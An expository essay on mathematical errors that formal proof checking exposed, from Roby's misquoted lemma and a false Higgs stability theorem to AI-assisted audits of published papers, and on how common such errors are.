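About halfway through Flyspeck, Hales's team discovered a gap in the written argument of the original proof. Timothy Chow calls it a "non-trivial gap" in a message that Paulson (2015) answers in *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler*. Hales and five co-authors published the repair in a revision of the proof. The referees' remaining doubt was about the computations, so they had evidently missed this gap. Their overall judgment was still right, because the theorem is true and the approach worked.

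Paulson, who created Isabelle, was not surprised, because formalizing almost any mathematics turns up small gaps. Most are obvious steps, and a few are overlooked degenerate cases. His favourite example comes from Newton's *Principia*. Jacques Fleuriot, then Paulson's student, formalized some of its arguments about infinitely small quantities and found a step that was not valid under the modern rules for such quantities, though the same conclusion could be reached another way.

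### The odd order theorem

A *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a solid. A group is *solvable* if, roughly, one can build it in stages from groups in which the order of operations does not matter. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron form the smallest group that is not solvable. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. Their proof filled 255 pages, and the later classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on it.

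Unlike Hales, Gonthier had no dispute to settle, because few people doubted the odd order theorem and its proof needs no large computation. Gonthier's team chose it to find out whether a proof assistant could handle a long proof that draws on many parts of ordinary algebra. They finished in 2012 after six years, with about 150,000 lines of Coq and no axioms beyond Coq's own logic. Much of the work went into general libraries on groups, linear algebra and Galois theory, which others could reuse. The check confirmed the theorem, and the project reported no serious flaw in the argument. The team followed two later books that simplify the proof, not the original 1963 paper, so the result reflects well on the mathematicians who had reworked the proof since then.

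### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn asked for a machine check of one of his own proofs because he did not fully trust it. He and Dustin Clausen were developing *condensed mathematics*, which replaces the usual notion of a topological space with a more flexible one. The proof was for a theorem the new theory needed in order to cover the analysis of real numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked it out in a week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head, and did not write it down until November. The argument had so many interacting parts that he could have missed something.

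The theorem is difficult partly because it concerns spaces that are not convex. An example is the set of points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. It contains (1,0) and (0,1) but not the point halfway between them, since √½ + √½ is about 1.41. Many standard tools of analysis assume that a set contains such midpoints.

In December 2020 Scholze posted a challenge on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an advocate of Lean. Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he said might be his most important so far, and wrote, "Better be sure it's correct". Johan Commelin led about a dozen volunteers, who divided the proof into lemmas while Scholze answered their questions online. By May 29, 2021, they had formalized the part that worried him most, and they finished formalizing the full theorem in July 2022.

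The proof was correct apart from small imprecisions, one of which briefly alarmed Scholze, as he explained on the same blog in June 2021. The argument uses the size of a whole class of elements, defined as the greatest lower bound of the sizes of its members. There may be no member of exactly this size, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have greatest lower bound 0 but don't include 0. One can still pick a member whose size is as close to the bound as one likes, but the estimates that follow then need a little slack. The repair was easy, but Scholze thought a human referee would probably have overlooked the problem, and it was the kind of slip he had been afraid of.

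The project also changed how Scholze understood the theorem, which he had proved without a clear idea of why it worked. Going through the proof with the volunteers, he came to see that its central move turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. Commelin also found that a simpler, explicit construction could replace one of the advanced tools in the original proof. These insights came from people explaining each step to one another in enough detail to write it in Lean, not from Lean's check alone. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that he now saw "no real obstruction" to formalizing whatever one wants.

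### A misquoted lemma behind Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993 and submitted a 200-page manuscript, which the journal's editor divided among six reviewers, according to Nautilus. One of them, Nick Katz, went through it with Luc Illusie for two months. A reviewer's question exposed the proof's most serious gap, long before anyone tried to formalize it. Wiles, later joined by Richard Taylor, needed a year to get around the gap, and did so by returning to an approach Wiles had earlier given up.

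In 2024, Buzzard began a five-year project to formalize a modern version of the proof. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández, who were working on material the project would need, soon found a mistake in a paper from the 1960s.

The paper concerns *divided powers*, which are substitutes for xⁿ/n! in number systems where one cannot always divide by n!. One such system consists of the fractions whose denominators are not multiples of 3. It does not contain 1/6, so one cannot always divide by 3! = 6. But if x is a multiple of 3, then xⁿ/n! is always in the system, and is itself a multiple of 3 when n is at least 1. For example, when x = 3 and n = 3, it is 27/6 = 9/2. In *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean*, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) explain that integrating a polynomial introduces denominators, which divided powers help geometers handle. Pierre Berthelot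 based crystalline cohomology on divided powers, and Wiles and his collaborators used that theory.

Norbert Roby had constructed the most general system of divided powers for a given *module* M (a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by elements of a ring R). It is written Γ_R(M). In an earlier paper, Roby had correctly proved what happens when one enlarges R to a bigger ring S:

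S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

The symbol S ⊗ M stands for M with its multipliers extended from R to S. In the proof of a lemma in 1965, however, Roby quoted the result as

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M),

as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, report. A small example shows that this is false. Let R be the real numbers, let S be the complex numbers, and let M be the complex numbers too. The simplest part of Γ_R(M), its degree-one part, is a copy of M, which has dimension 2 over the reals. Extending the multipliers gives a space of dimension 2 over the complex numbers. The degree-one part of Γ_S(M) is again M, but over the complex numbers M has dimension 1. The two sides do not match.

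Roby used the false version to show that Γ_S(M) has divided powers, so the proof was broken. The theorem was not. Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a sound argument in an appendix to a book, and Roby had published another proof. The repair in Lean follows the Berthelot–Ogus idea:

1. Replace the given ring by a ring of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, which has the given ring as a quotient, and replace M by a module with a basis.
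2. Enlarge the polynomial ring to include all fractions. Here one can divide by n!, so xⁿ/n! provides divided powers.
3. Check that the divided powers of elements defined without fractions can also be written without fractions.
4. Return to the original ring and module, after checking that this does not give two different values to the same divided power.

Buzzard made the story public in December 2024. A year later, the Lean version of this construction was about 900 lines long and still took one of Roby's other propositions as an axiom. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández remark that most people in the field treat these objects as black boxes. Later authors therefore used the theorem, which is true, and not its proof, so the mistake could remain in the foundations for almost sixty years without affecting anyone's work.

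### The complete formalization of 2026

Buzzard's team had planned only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the 1980s. In August 2026 Anthropic set its AI model Claude to work on the whole proof. After some failed attempts, dozens of Claude agents completed it in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. People occasionally set priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

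Buzzard rebuilt a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has over 13.4 million lines, and ran a separate check on it. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof is correct. Its main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but an earlier formal proof by other mathematicians covers every odd prime below 37, so no exponent is missing.

As far as Buzzard can tell, the formalization simply follows the early literature, and mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. The errors that turned up were the agents' own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records several lemmas that one agent wrote or approved and another then found to be false. On the last evening, an agent noticed that a lemma it had approved relied on an invalid cancellation. The lemma treated two maps as equal because they became equal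 after multiplication by r. On a clock face, doubling sends both 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock to 2 o'clock, so different hours can have the same double. The cancellation would have been valid for maps that respect addition, but the lemma did not require this.

A false lemma like this one wastes effort, but it should not end up in the finished proof, because its proof would have to pass the kernel's check. Agents reviewed each other's statements mainly to avoid spending days on something unprovable.

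The result is much less useful to a reader than the earlier projects. It proves the big theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem only in the special cases it needs. About two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and Anthropic published the code without comments. Buzzard's project continues because its promised results also include additions to Mathlib and a document through which people can explore the modern proof. Its budget is £1 million over five years, and Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

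### Where the mistakes were

The checks confirmed every one of these theorems, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody spends six years, or 20 work-years, on a theorem that experts expect to be false. Even Scholze, who had real doubts, had good reason to think the new proof he was checking would work. The projects therefore show that famous theorems with well-studied proofs are usually true, but they don't measure the error rate in ordinary papers.

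The flaws that formalization exposed were mostly in steps that looked routine. Roby misquoted a theorem he had proved himself, Scholze's slip concerned a standard definition, and the usual arguments about maps relied on a picture for a fact about rings. The flaws in Euclid and Hilbert were similar, since their hardest ideas were sound but they left out steps about which points lie between which. A proof assistant checks routine steps as carefully as difficult ones. By contrast, human readers found Kempe's error and the gap in Wiles's first proof, which were both in the new and difficult part of the argument, where a critical reader would look first.

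Mathematicians repaired Roby's and Scholze's mistakes quickly once they found them. In both cases they had a readable argument, so they could see what the faulty step was meant to achieve. When an AI system produces a formal proof before anyone has a readable one, as happened with the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians have no such argument to fall back on if the check turns out to be faulty.

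## Which published results turned out to be false or unproved?

The famous theorems all passed their checks, but some less famous results did not. People formalizing research papers have found false claims in two well-known physics papers and broken proofs of true theorems in geometry and number theory. Most of these people were building libraries of formal mathematics, not looking for mistakes.

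### How a missing claim comes to light

A proof assistant's kernel rejects a step until the writer has proved everything the step needs. The assistant does not explain what is wrong with the argument, but this requirement can expose a gap, as in an unpublished proof by Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist.

In a magic square, every row, every column and both diagonals have the same sum. A well-known open question is whether a 3×3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. Fukui wrote a sixty-page proof that it cannot and submitted it to a number theory journal in 2026. The reviewer did not look for an error, saying that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain one that is hard to find. The reviewer suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI coding agents, and Fukui, who had never written any Lean code, did so.

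The proof used induction on k, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Lean accepted the cases up to k = 2. For larger k, the argument works only if certain expressions never take a square value. Fukui had shown only that none of these expressions is the square of a polynomial, which is a weaker statement. For example, 2t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 2 it equals 9, which is a square number.

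In ordinary prose, "is not a square" can mean either thing, so a reader can switch from one meaning to the other without noticing. In Lean they are different statements, and a proof of one cannot be used in a step that needs the other. Fukui had to write the stronger claim as a separate hypothesis, and then saw that the sixty pages contained no proof of it. Lean accepted a proof that no such magic square exists if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis may well be true, so the result is unproved, not refuted. Fukui adds that Lean did not find the gap as a referee would. The manuscript's author still had to work out where it had skipped the claim.

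### A stability test that an unstable potential passes

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found that the main theorem of a widely used physics paper is false. The paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006), studies a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics that has two Higgs fields instead of one. It gives a test for whether the model's potential V is *stable*, meaning that V never falls below some fixed number, and this test became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error.

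One can write the potential as

V = r·J₂(k) + r²·J₄(k),

where r ≥ 0 measures the overall size of the two fields and k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) is a point in a ball of radius 1. The 2006 theorem rests on the claim that V is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is 0 and J₂(k) is not negative.

This is the right condition for any single k. If J₄(k) is positive, the r² term dominates when r is large, and if J₄(k) is 0, the remaining term is never negative. So V has a lowest value for each k. But stability requires one lower bound that works for every k, and these lowest values might decrease without limit as k varies.

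In Tooby-Smith's counterexample they do. It has J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)².

1. J₄ is never negative, and it is 0 only where k₁ = 1. The only such point in the ball has k₂ = 0, so J₂ is 0 there and the 2006 condition holds.
2. Take k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) for a small angle t. Then V = −r sin t + r²(1 − cos t)².
3. As r varies, the lowest value of this expression is −sin²t / 4(1 − cos t)², which is roughly −1/t².
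4. For t = 0.1 the lowest value is about −100, which V reaches when r is about 2,000. For t = 0.01 it is about −10,000. So V has no lower bound.

The mistake was to treat "for every k there is a bound" as if it meant "there is a bound that works for every k". Tooby-Smith's Lean definition of stability begins with "there exists c such that for all" values of the fields, so anyone proving stability has to give the bound before considering any particular k.

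The correct test also requires a single constant C such that J₂² ≤ C·J₄ wherever J₂ is negative, because the lowest value of V at such a point is −J₂²/4J₄. Maniatis and colleagues have since added this condition to their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith.

The error affects only borderline potentials, for which J₂ and J₄ are both 0 at some k. If J₄ is positive throughout the ball, it has a positive minimum there, so one bound works for every k. Many physicists consider only the r² term when they discuss stability, and Tooby-Smith does not expect much damage to later results. Still, the false theorem had been a standard reference for twenty years. Lean accepted a formal proof that the counterexample passes the test and is unstable, which makes the evidence against the theorem unusually strong.

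### The miracle move

Tooby-Smith believed this was the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization. But several years earlier, Isabelle users had found one in a 1999 letter by Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein that helped start quantum game theory.

The letter is about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Alice and Bob, each cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each. In the quantum version, the players act on a pair of entangled quantum bits, and a move is a matrix that depends on two angles, θ and φ. Cooperating is θ = 0 and defecting is θ = 180°, both with φ = 0.

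Eisert and co-authors also considered an unfair game in which Alice can use any of these moves but Bob has to keep φ at 0. They claimed that Alice then has a "miracle move", with both angles at 90°, that earns at least 3 points and leaves Bob with at most ½, whatever Bob does. Bordg and He (2019), in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, worked out the payoffs when the entanglement is as strong as possible:

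- Alice gets 3 − 2 sin θ.
- Bob gets ½(1 + sin θ).

If Bob cooperates or defects, sin θ is 0 and the payoffs are 3 and ½, as claimed. But Bob's best reply is θ = 90°, which gives both players 1 point, the same as when both defect, so the dilemma returns.

Testing the claim on Bob's two familiar moves, or on a coin toss between them, would not have revealed the problem. The coin toss also gives Alice 3 points and Bob ½ on average. Bob's move at 90° has the same average payoffs as the coin toss when Alice cooperates or defects, and differs from it only when she plays a quantum move.

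A 2002 survey of quantum game theory repeated the claim. The survey had the wrong sign on both sine terms, giving Alice 3 + 2 sin θ and Bob ½(1 − sin θ). The claim would have been true if these formulas had been correct.

The error emerged during work on a quantum computing library that Bordg, Lachnitt and He (2020) describe in *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle verified their formal proofs of the letter's main results about the fair game, including that a different quantum move earns both players 3 points when both use it, and that neither can then gain by switching to another move. The error was in the claim about the unfair game. Eisert and co-authors acknowledged the mistake, found a way to restore their conclusion about the miracle move, and published an erratum in 2020.

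Human readers had already found a different fault in the letter. In a 2001 comment, Benjamin and Hayden pointed out that matrices with two angles are only some of the possible quantum moves. If the players can use all of them, every move has an ideal counter-move, and no pair of definite moves is stable. Isabelle's check does not conflict with this, because the formal theorem is explicitly about the two-angle moves, and checking the proof does not test whether that restriction makes physical sense.

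The article about the library also contains a slip, which Isabelle would not catch because it checks only the formal text. Bordg, Lachnitt and He print the same expression twice when they contrast the survey's formula for Bob's payoff with the correct one. The comment by Bordg and He has the right signs.

### An inequality that points the wrong way

The Morse lemma is a basic result about *hyperbolic* spaces, in which triangles are thin, so that each side stays close to the other two. To make this exact, fix a point w and let

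(x,y) = ½(d(x,w) + d(y,w) − d(x,y)),

where d is distance. This measures roughly how far the shortest paths from w to x and from w to y run together. A space is δ-hyperbolic if (x,z) is always at least the smaller of (x,y) and (y,z), minus δ.

A *quasi-geodesic* is a path along which the distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the time between them. For some constants λ and C, the distance between the positions at any times s and t is at least |s − t|/λ − C and at most λ|s − t| + C. The Morse lemma states that in a hyperbolic space such a path stays within a fixed distance of the shortest path between its ends, however far apart the ends are. This is false in the ordinary plane. A path that goes L miles east and then L miles north is a quasi-geodesic with λ = √2 and C = 0, but its corner is L/√2 miles from the straight line between its ends, which grows with L.

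Shchur (2013), in *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, gave a bound for this distance that is the best possible up to a constant factor. The bound was Kλ²(C + δ), with K about 37,723. At one point, the proof uses the inequality

Σ e^(−Xᵢ)·(Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt = 1,

where the numbers Xᵢ are decreasing. Each term on the left is the area of a rectangle that stands on the interval from Xᵢ to Xᵢ₋₁. Its height is the value of the curve e^(−t) at the left end of the interval, where the curve is highest. The rectangles therefore cover more than the area under the curve, and the sum can be larger than the integral. If there is a single step, from 10 down to 0, the sum is 10. Using the height at the right end would have made the inequality correct.

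Sébastien Gouëzel noticed the problem while building an Isabelle library on hyperbolic spaces. Reversing the inequality would not have helped, because the proof needed an upper bound. *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (Gouëzel and Shchur, 2018) keeps the overall strategy but replaces this step with a longer argument by induction on the length of the path. The new argument uses the fact that if part of a path stays far from a shortest path, its projection onto that shortest path is very short. Moving that part 5δ closer roughly halves its length, and one can repeat this many times.

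Isabelle accepted the new proof, and the constant fell from about 37,723 to 92. Some of this improvement came from working in a proof assistant, where Gouëzel and Shchur could tighten an estimate and see at once whether the rest of the proof still worked. The simplified version they wrote for human readers gives a weaker constant of 2,460.

They also had to add a condition to a standard lemma for replacing a quasi-geodesic with a continuous one that has the same ends. The ends must be at least 2C apart. Textbooks usually leave this out, but the omission has caused no trouble because every application satisfies the condition.

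### A number larger than 101

The false step in the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture is even simpler. The conjecture concerns lists of n whole numbers that add up to 0, where no two entries share a prime factor and no smaller part of the list adds up to 0. The *quality* of a list is the logarithm of its largest entry, ignoring sign, divided by the logarithm of the product of the distinct primes that divide its entries. For the list 1, 8, −9, the primes are 2 and 3, so the quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. Ramaekers conjectured that, for each n and any number greater than 1, only finitely many lists have a quality above that number.

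Rupert Hölzl, Sören Kleine and Frank Stephan disproved this for every n from 5 upwards by constructing infinite families of lists. For n of 6 or more, they used the identity

(100y − 2)y⁵ = (x² + 10y³)² + (10y − 1)x⁴ + (x − y)⁵ − (x + y)⁵.

The four terms on the right become entries of the list, so x² + 10y³ and 10y − 1 must not share a factor. With their choice of x, the two share a factor exactly when 101 divides 10y − 1. They argued that this cannot happen because 101 is prime and 10y − 1 is greater than 101, but multiples of 101 such as 202 are also greater than 101. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, gives a value that the original proof allows, y = 11! × 190 = 7,584,192,000, for which 10y − 1 = 75,841,919,999 = 101 × 750,910,099.

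Choosing y to be a multiple of 101 repairs the argument. Then 10y − 1 is one less than a multiple of 101, so 101 cannot divide it. With this change Lean accepted the disproof, which gives infinite families with qualities approaching 5/4.

Tan also found faults in the original arguments that no smaller part of the list adds up to 0. These were "serpentine and highly non-rigorous", and Tan replaced them with a new method that merges blocks of entries into single numbers. Some other changes were only simplifications, such as dropping two conditions that a lemma never used.

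### Did Newton make a mistake?

Paulson's favourite example, a gap that Jacques Fleuriot found in Newton's *Principia*, is harder to classify. The gap is in the proof of one of the book's most important results, that the force on a planet moving in an ellipse must weaken with the square of the distance. In *Proving Newton's Propositio Kepleriana using Geometry and Nonstandard Analysis in Isabelle*, Fleuriot and Paulson reproduced the result using geometry and *nonstandard analysis*, a theory from the 1960s that gives exact rules for infinitely small quantities.

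These rules are stricter than intuition suggests. If ε is infinitely small, then ε and 2ε are infinitely close, but dividing both by ε gives 1 and 2, which are not.

Newton's step breaks these rules, but they did not exist in his time. It is one of the steps that mathematicians accepted at the time but that do not meet later standards, the category Hamami adds for readings of Greek diagrams. Breaking the rules shows that one cannot translate the proof line by line into this particular modern theory. That is much weaker evidence of a mistake than an inequality pointing the wrong way, which was already wrong in 2013.

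### What the checker rejected and what people noticed

A kernel did not find the error by itself in any of these cases. A rejection shows only that the text given to the kernel is not a proof. The original argument may be wrong, or the person formalizing it may have left out a fact or translated a definition badly. Scott, for example, nearly concluded that Hilbert had made an error when he could not get one of Hilbert's steps accepted, but the step was correct.

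A person always had to diagnose the problem. Gouëzel noticed the reversed inequality while writing the formal proof, and Fukui saw the gap when reading a hypothesis that Lean had accepted. An attentive reader could have found either problem on paper, but someone writing a formal proof has to settle doubtful steps that a reader can accept and move past. The same thing happened with Roby's misquoted lemma on divided powers.

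The kernels contributed by confirming the counterexample and corrections that people then produced. Lean accepted Tooby-Smith's counterexample, which proves the 2006 claim false. It also accepted Tan's repair, and Isabelle accepted the new proof of the Morse lemma. This checking matters because corrections can also be wrong, as Frege's repair of law V was.

Lean's kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses are true, so it cannot detect an error in a result that a formalization assumes. The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture states that the only positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces, are the highly symmetric examples already known. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026), in *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, proved it in those dimensions and formalized much of the argument in about 240,000 lines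 of Lean. Formalizing all the background would have been too much work, so they took results from the literature as hypotheses, 48 of them at one stage.

Daura Serrano and colleagues therefore had an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra look for flaws in the project. It spent several hours trying either to prove the next case of the conjecture, which was more than they thought possible, or to refute one of the borrowed results. It did not prove the next case, but it found that two of the hypotheses were wrong. One was an accurate translation of a published statement that is itself false. The other did not match its source, so the error was in the formalization and not in the literature. They corrected both quickly. Lean had accepted everything up to then, and they judged that it would have been hard to derive a contradiction even with the false hypotheses in place.

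They later reduced the number of borrowed results to 17 by proving the others in Lean. Comparing the formal proof with a late draft of their article also revealed small errors in the draft.

### Voevodsky's errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, turned to proof assistants because of mistakes in his own published work, which people had found without a computer. Fukui recounts that Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. A well-known paper he wrote in 1989 and published in 1991 also contained a false claim. The errors lasted because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale, and he spent his last years developing new foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

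The later cases mostly support him. The miracle move and the stability theorem each stood for about twenty years, and the faulty inequality for about five, until someone tried to formalize the work. But Lean did not catch the false statement in the LeBrun–Salamon project, because its users had taken the statement from the literature on trust. The same habit had kept Voevodsky's errors hidden. A proof assistant removes the need for that trust only where someone has also formalized the borrowed results.

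## How common are such errors, and why do careful readers miss them?

Nobody knows what share of published mathematics is wrong. The errors in the last section were found in papers that someone chose to formalize, so they don't show how many other papers have similar faults. Several people have tried to count, and their figures range from under 2 per cent of papers to over 60 per cent. None of these figures is an error rate for mathematics, because nobody has checked a random sample of published papers, each count defines errors differently, and authors repair many mistakes without publishing a correction.

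### Counts by human readers

The best-known figure comes from 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley and an unusually careful reader, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through them for *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) and counted 28 papers with an error, or a third, and 11 with an incorrect result, or 13 per cent. Lamport defined an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct, and tried to leave out mistakes that were easy to fix.

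The percentage of papers with incorrect theorems is easy to confuse with the percentage with incorrect proofs. Lamport told audiences for years that about a third of papers contain incorrect *theorems*, but withdrew the claim in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) because the figure also covers incorrect proofs.

The papers Bergman reviewed were all in ring theory, and Lamport had to judge from the reviews what each author had believed. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times, but settled one borderline case the second time so that the totals would agree.

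Lamport knew of only one other study with relevant data, published by Joseph Grcar in 2013. Grcar counted how many papers had later received a published correction. According to Fukui, Grcar found that the correction rate is very low in mathematics, although the literature is not notably freer of error than that of other fields. A low rate could mean that papers contain few mistakes or that people rarely publish corrections. Lamport says Grcar remarked that authors report few errors this way, which suggests the second explanation.

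### Counts by AI systems

AI has made much larger counts possible. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics. The model GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and searched for explicit counterexamples. The study then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity:

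| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

About 6 per cent of the earlier papers have a major error. The share rises to 36 per cent if minor errors are included, and to 64 per cent if edge cases are also counted. Gehrunger thinks the rates fell in August partly because some authors had started running an AI check before posting. Another possible reason is that more of the recent papers are partly written by AI, and a model may be worse at detecting errors in such arguments.

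A search for counterexamples also misses every broken proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample. These were the majority in Bergman's reviews. Of the 28 papers with errors, 17 had no result that Bergman reported as incorrect.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes a much smaller check, in which an AI system flagged mistakes in five of a few dozen published papers and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of the mistakes were theorems that have counterexamples. Another was a faulty proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. A co-author had noticed the same fault a few months earlier, and the theorem still seems to hold. This is good evidence that the flags were reliable, but not evidence about the unflagged papers, since nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed.

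Two larger audits are harder to use. Rivin (2025) used an automated system to search tens of thousands of papers for errors, and *From Euler to Today* reports rates from 3.6 per cent in geometric topology to 13.6 per cent in the history of mathematics. The system compared each paper's argument with a proof that the system had produced. It flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and in four of them the verdict was that both Euler and the system were wrong. The article also gives two different rates for category theory, 6.1 per cent and 0, and two totals for the number of papers, over 37,000 and over 65,000.

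The other is a collection of papers, released in December 2026, that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 model translated into Lean. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the total as 28,000 papers in its headline and counts 1,109 records labelled "key claim disproved", which would be about 4 per cent. But the project warns that the label does not mean the paper is wrong, and nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* website describes the match between the formal statements and the originals as experimental and in need of human verification. If the translation is wrong, Lean may have disproved a claim that the paper never made.

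### Counts from formalized papers

Formalization projects cover fewer papers but check them more closely. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand. All 50 had appeared since 2020 in the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. Human reviewers and an AI audit together found slips in nine of the papers. Seven of the nine had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

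For example, one theorem about random polynomials of degree n fails when n = 2. Another gives an upper bound on a positive number as a product that includes log ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0, so the upper bound is also 0, which is impossible for a positive number.

So 14 per cent of these theorems were false as printed, though no intended statement has yet turned out to be false. By October 2, people using AI systems had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. The sample is biased toward theorems that were easy to state in Lean, which excludes large parts of geometry. It also covers only main theorems, which authors and referees presumably read more carefully than the rest of a paper.

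Other projects have formalized whole papers, with similar results. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize 20 published papers on optimization. Experts judged 473 of the 494 items faithful to the source. After people repaired the discrepancies in the other 21, Lean accepted all 20 papers. The experts allowed the agents to restore an assumption if the rest of the paper supported it, so this study would not have counted many slips like those in the *Annals* as errors.

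Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, used AI to formalize 20 papers in economics and computation, 14 of them Garg's own. Garg found no fatal mistake, only small bugs, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. The AI supplied new proofs for those theorems. People had checked few of the translated statements.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) gives figures for individual results, from three papers by the tool's own developers:

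- In a paper on optimal transport, Lean accepted all 12 results as printed.
- In a paper on treatment effects in extreme events, 5 of the 7 results needed repair.
- In a paper on neural causal models, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that no repair could save. Neither was a main result.

The apparent error rate in these three papers depends on which paper one chooses and what one counts. The five faulty results in the second paper go back to two independent mistakes, because three of the results relied on a faulty proposition (though their proofs also had errors of their own). One could count this as five errors, two errors or one faulty paper.

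### Corrections that nobody publishes

Experts know of many mistakes that no journal has corrected. Castillo-Ramirez says the corrections are part of the community's folklore. Ring theorists list some mistaken claims and serious gaps in proofs on a web page, *Errata for ring theory literature*.

Preprints are easier to repair, because an author can post a new version. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had posted a new version with a comment saying that it fixed a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. A collection like this would leave out papers corrected without a comment, and someone who reads only the final version sees a correct paper.

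Correcting a published result can be harder. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) describes a subtle error in a research monograph that went unnoticed for about 15 years. The faulty proof was the only one available, and other published work depended on the result. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a 2007 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain accused some journals of ignoring reports of serious errors or obstructing corrections. Both complaints are one-sided, but there is also a practical obstacle that involves no bad faith. Garg points out that mathematicians would be "drowning in errata" if every patched gap needed a published erratum.

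### Why readers miss errors

Referees check less than outsiders tend to assume. Fukui collects some of the evidence. Nathanson wrote in the *Notices* that many papers in refereed journals, and probably most, are not really refereed. Greiffenhagen interviewed editors of leading journals and found that they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance. The check for correctness comes later, is slow and doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Löwe showed that how often referees agree is not a measure of their reliability; two referees who miss the same mistake also agree. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines make the author mainly responsible for correctness.

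Even a referee who reads every line has to look for mistakes without knowing whether there are any. Confirming a mistake that someone else has pointed out is much easier. Castillo-Ramirez can confirm in a few minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, but checking every proof in a paper could take weeks.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured this difference in an AI model working on research-level problems. Their score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. The study did not test people, but they probably show the same difference.

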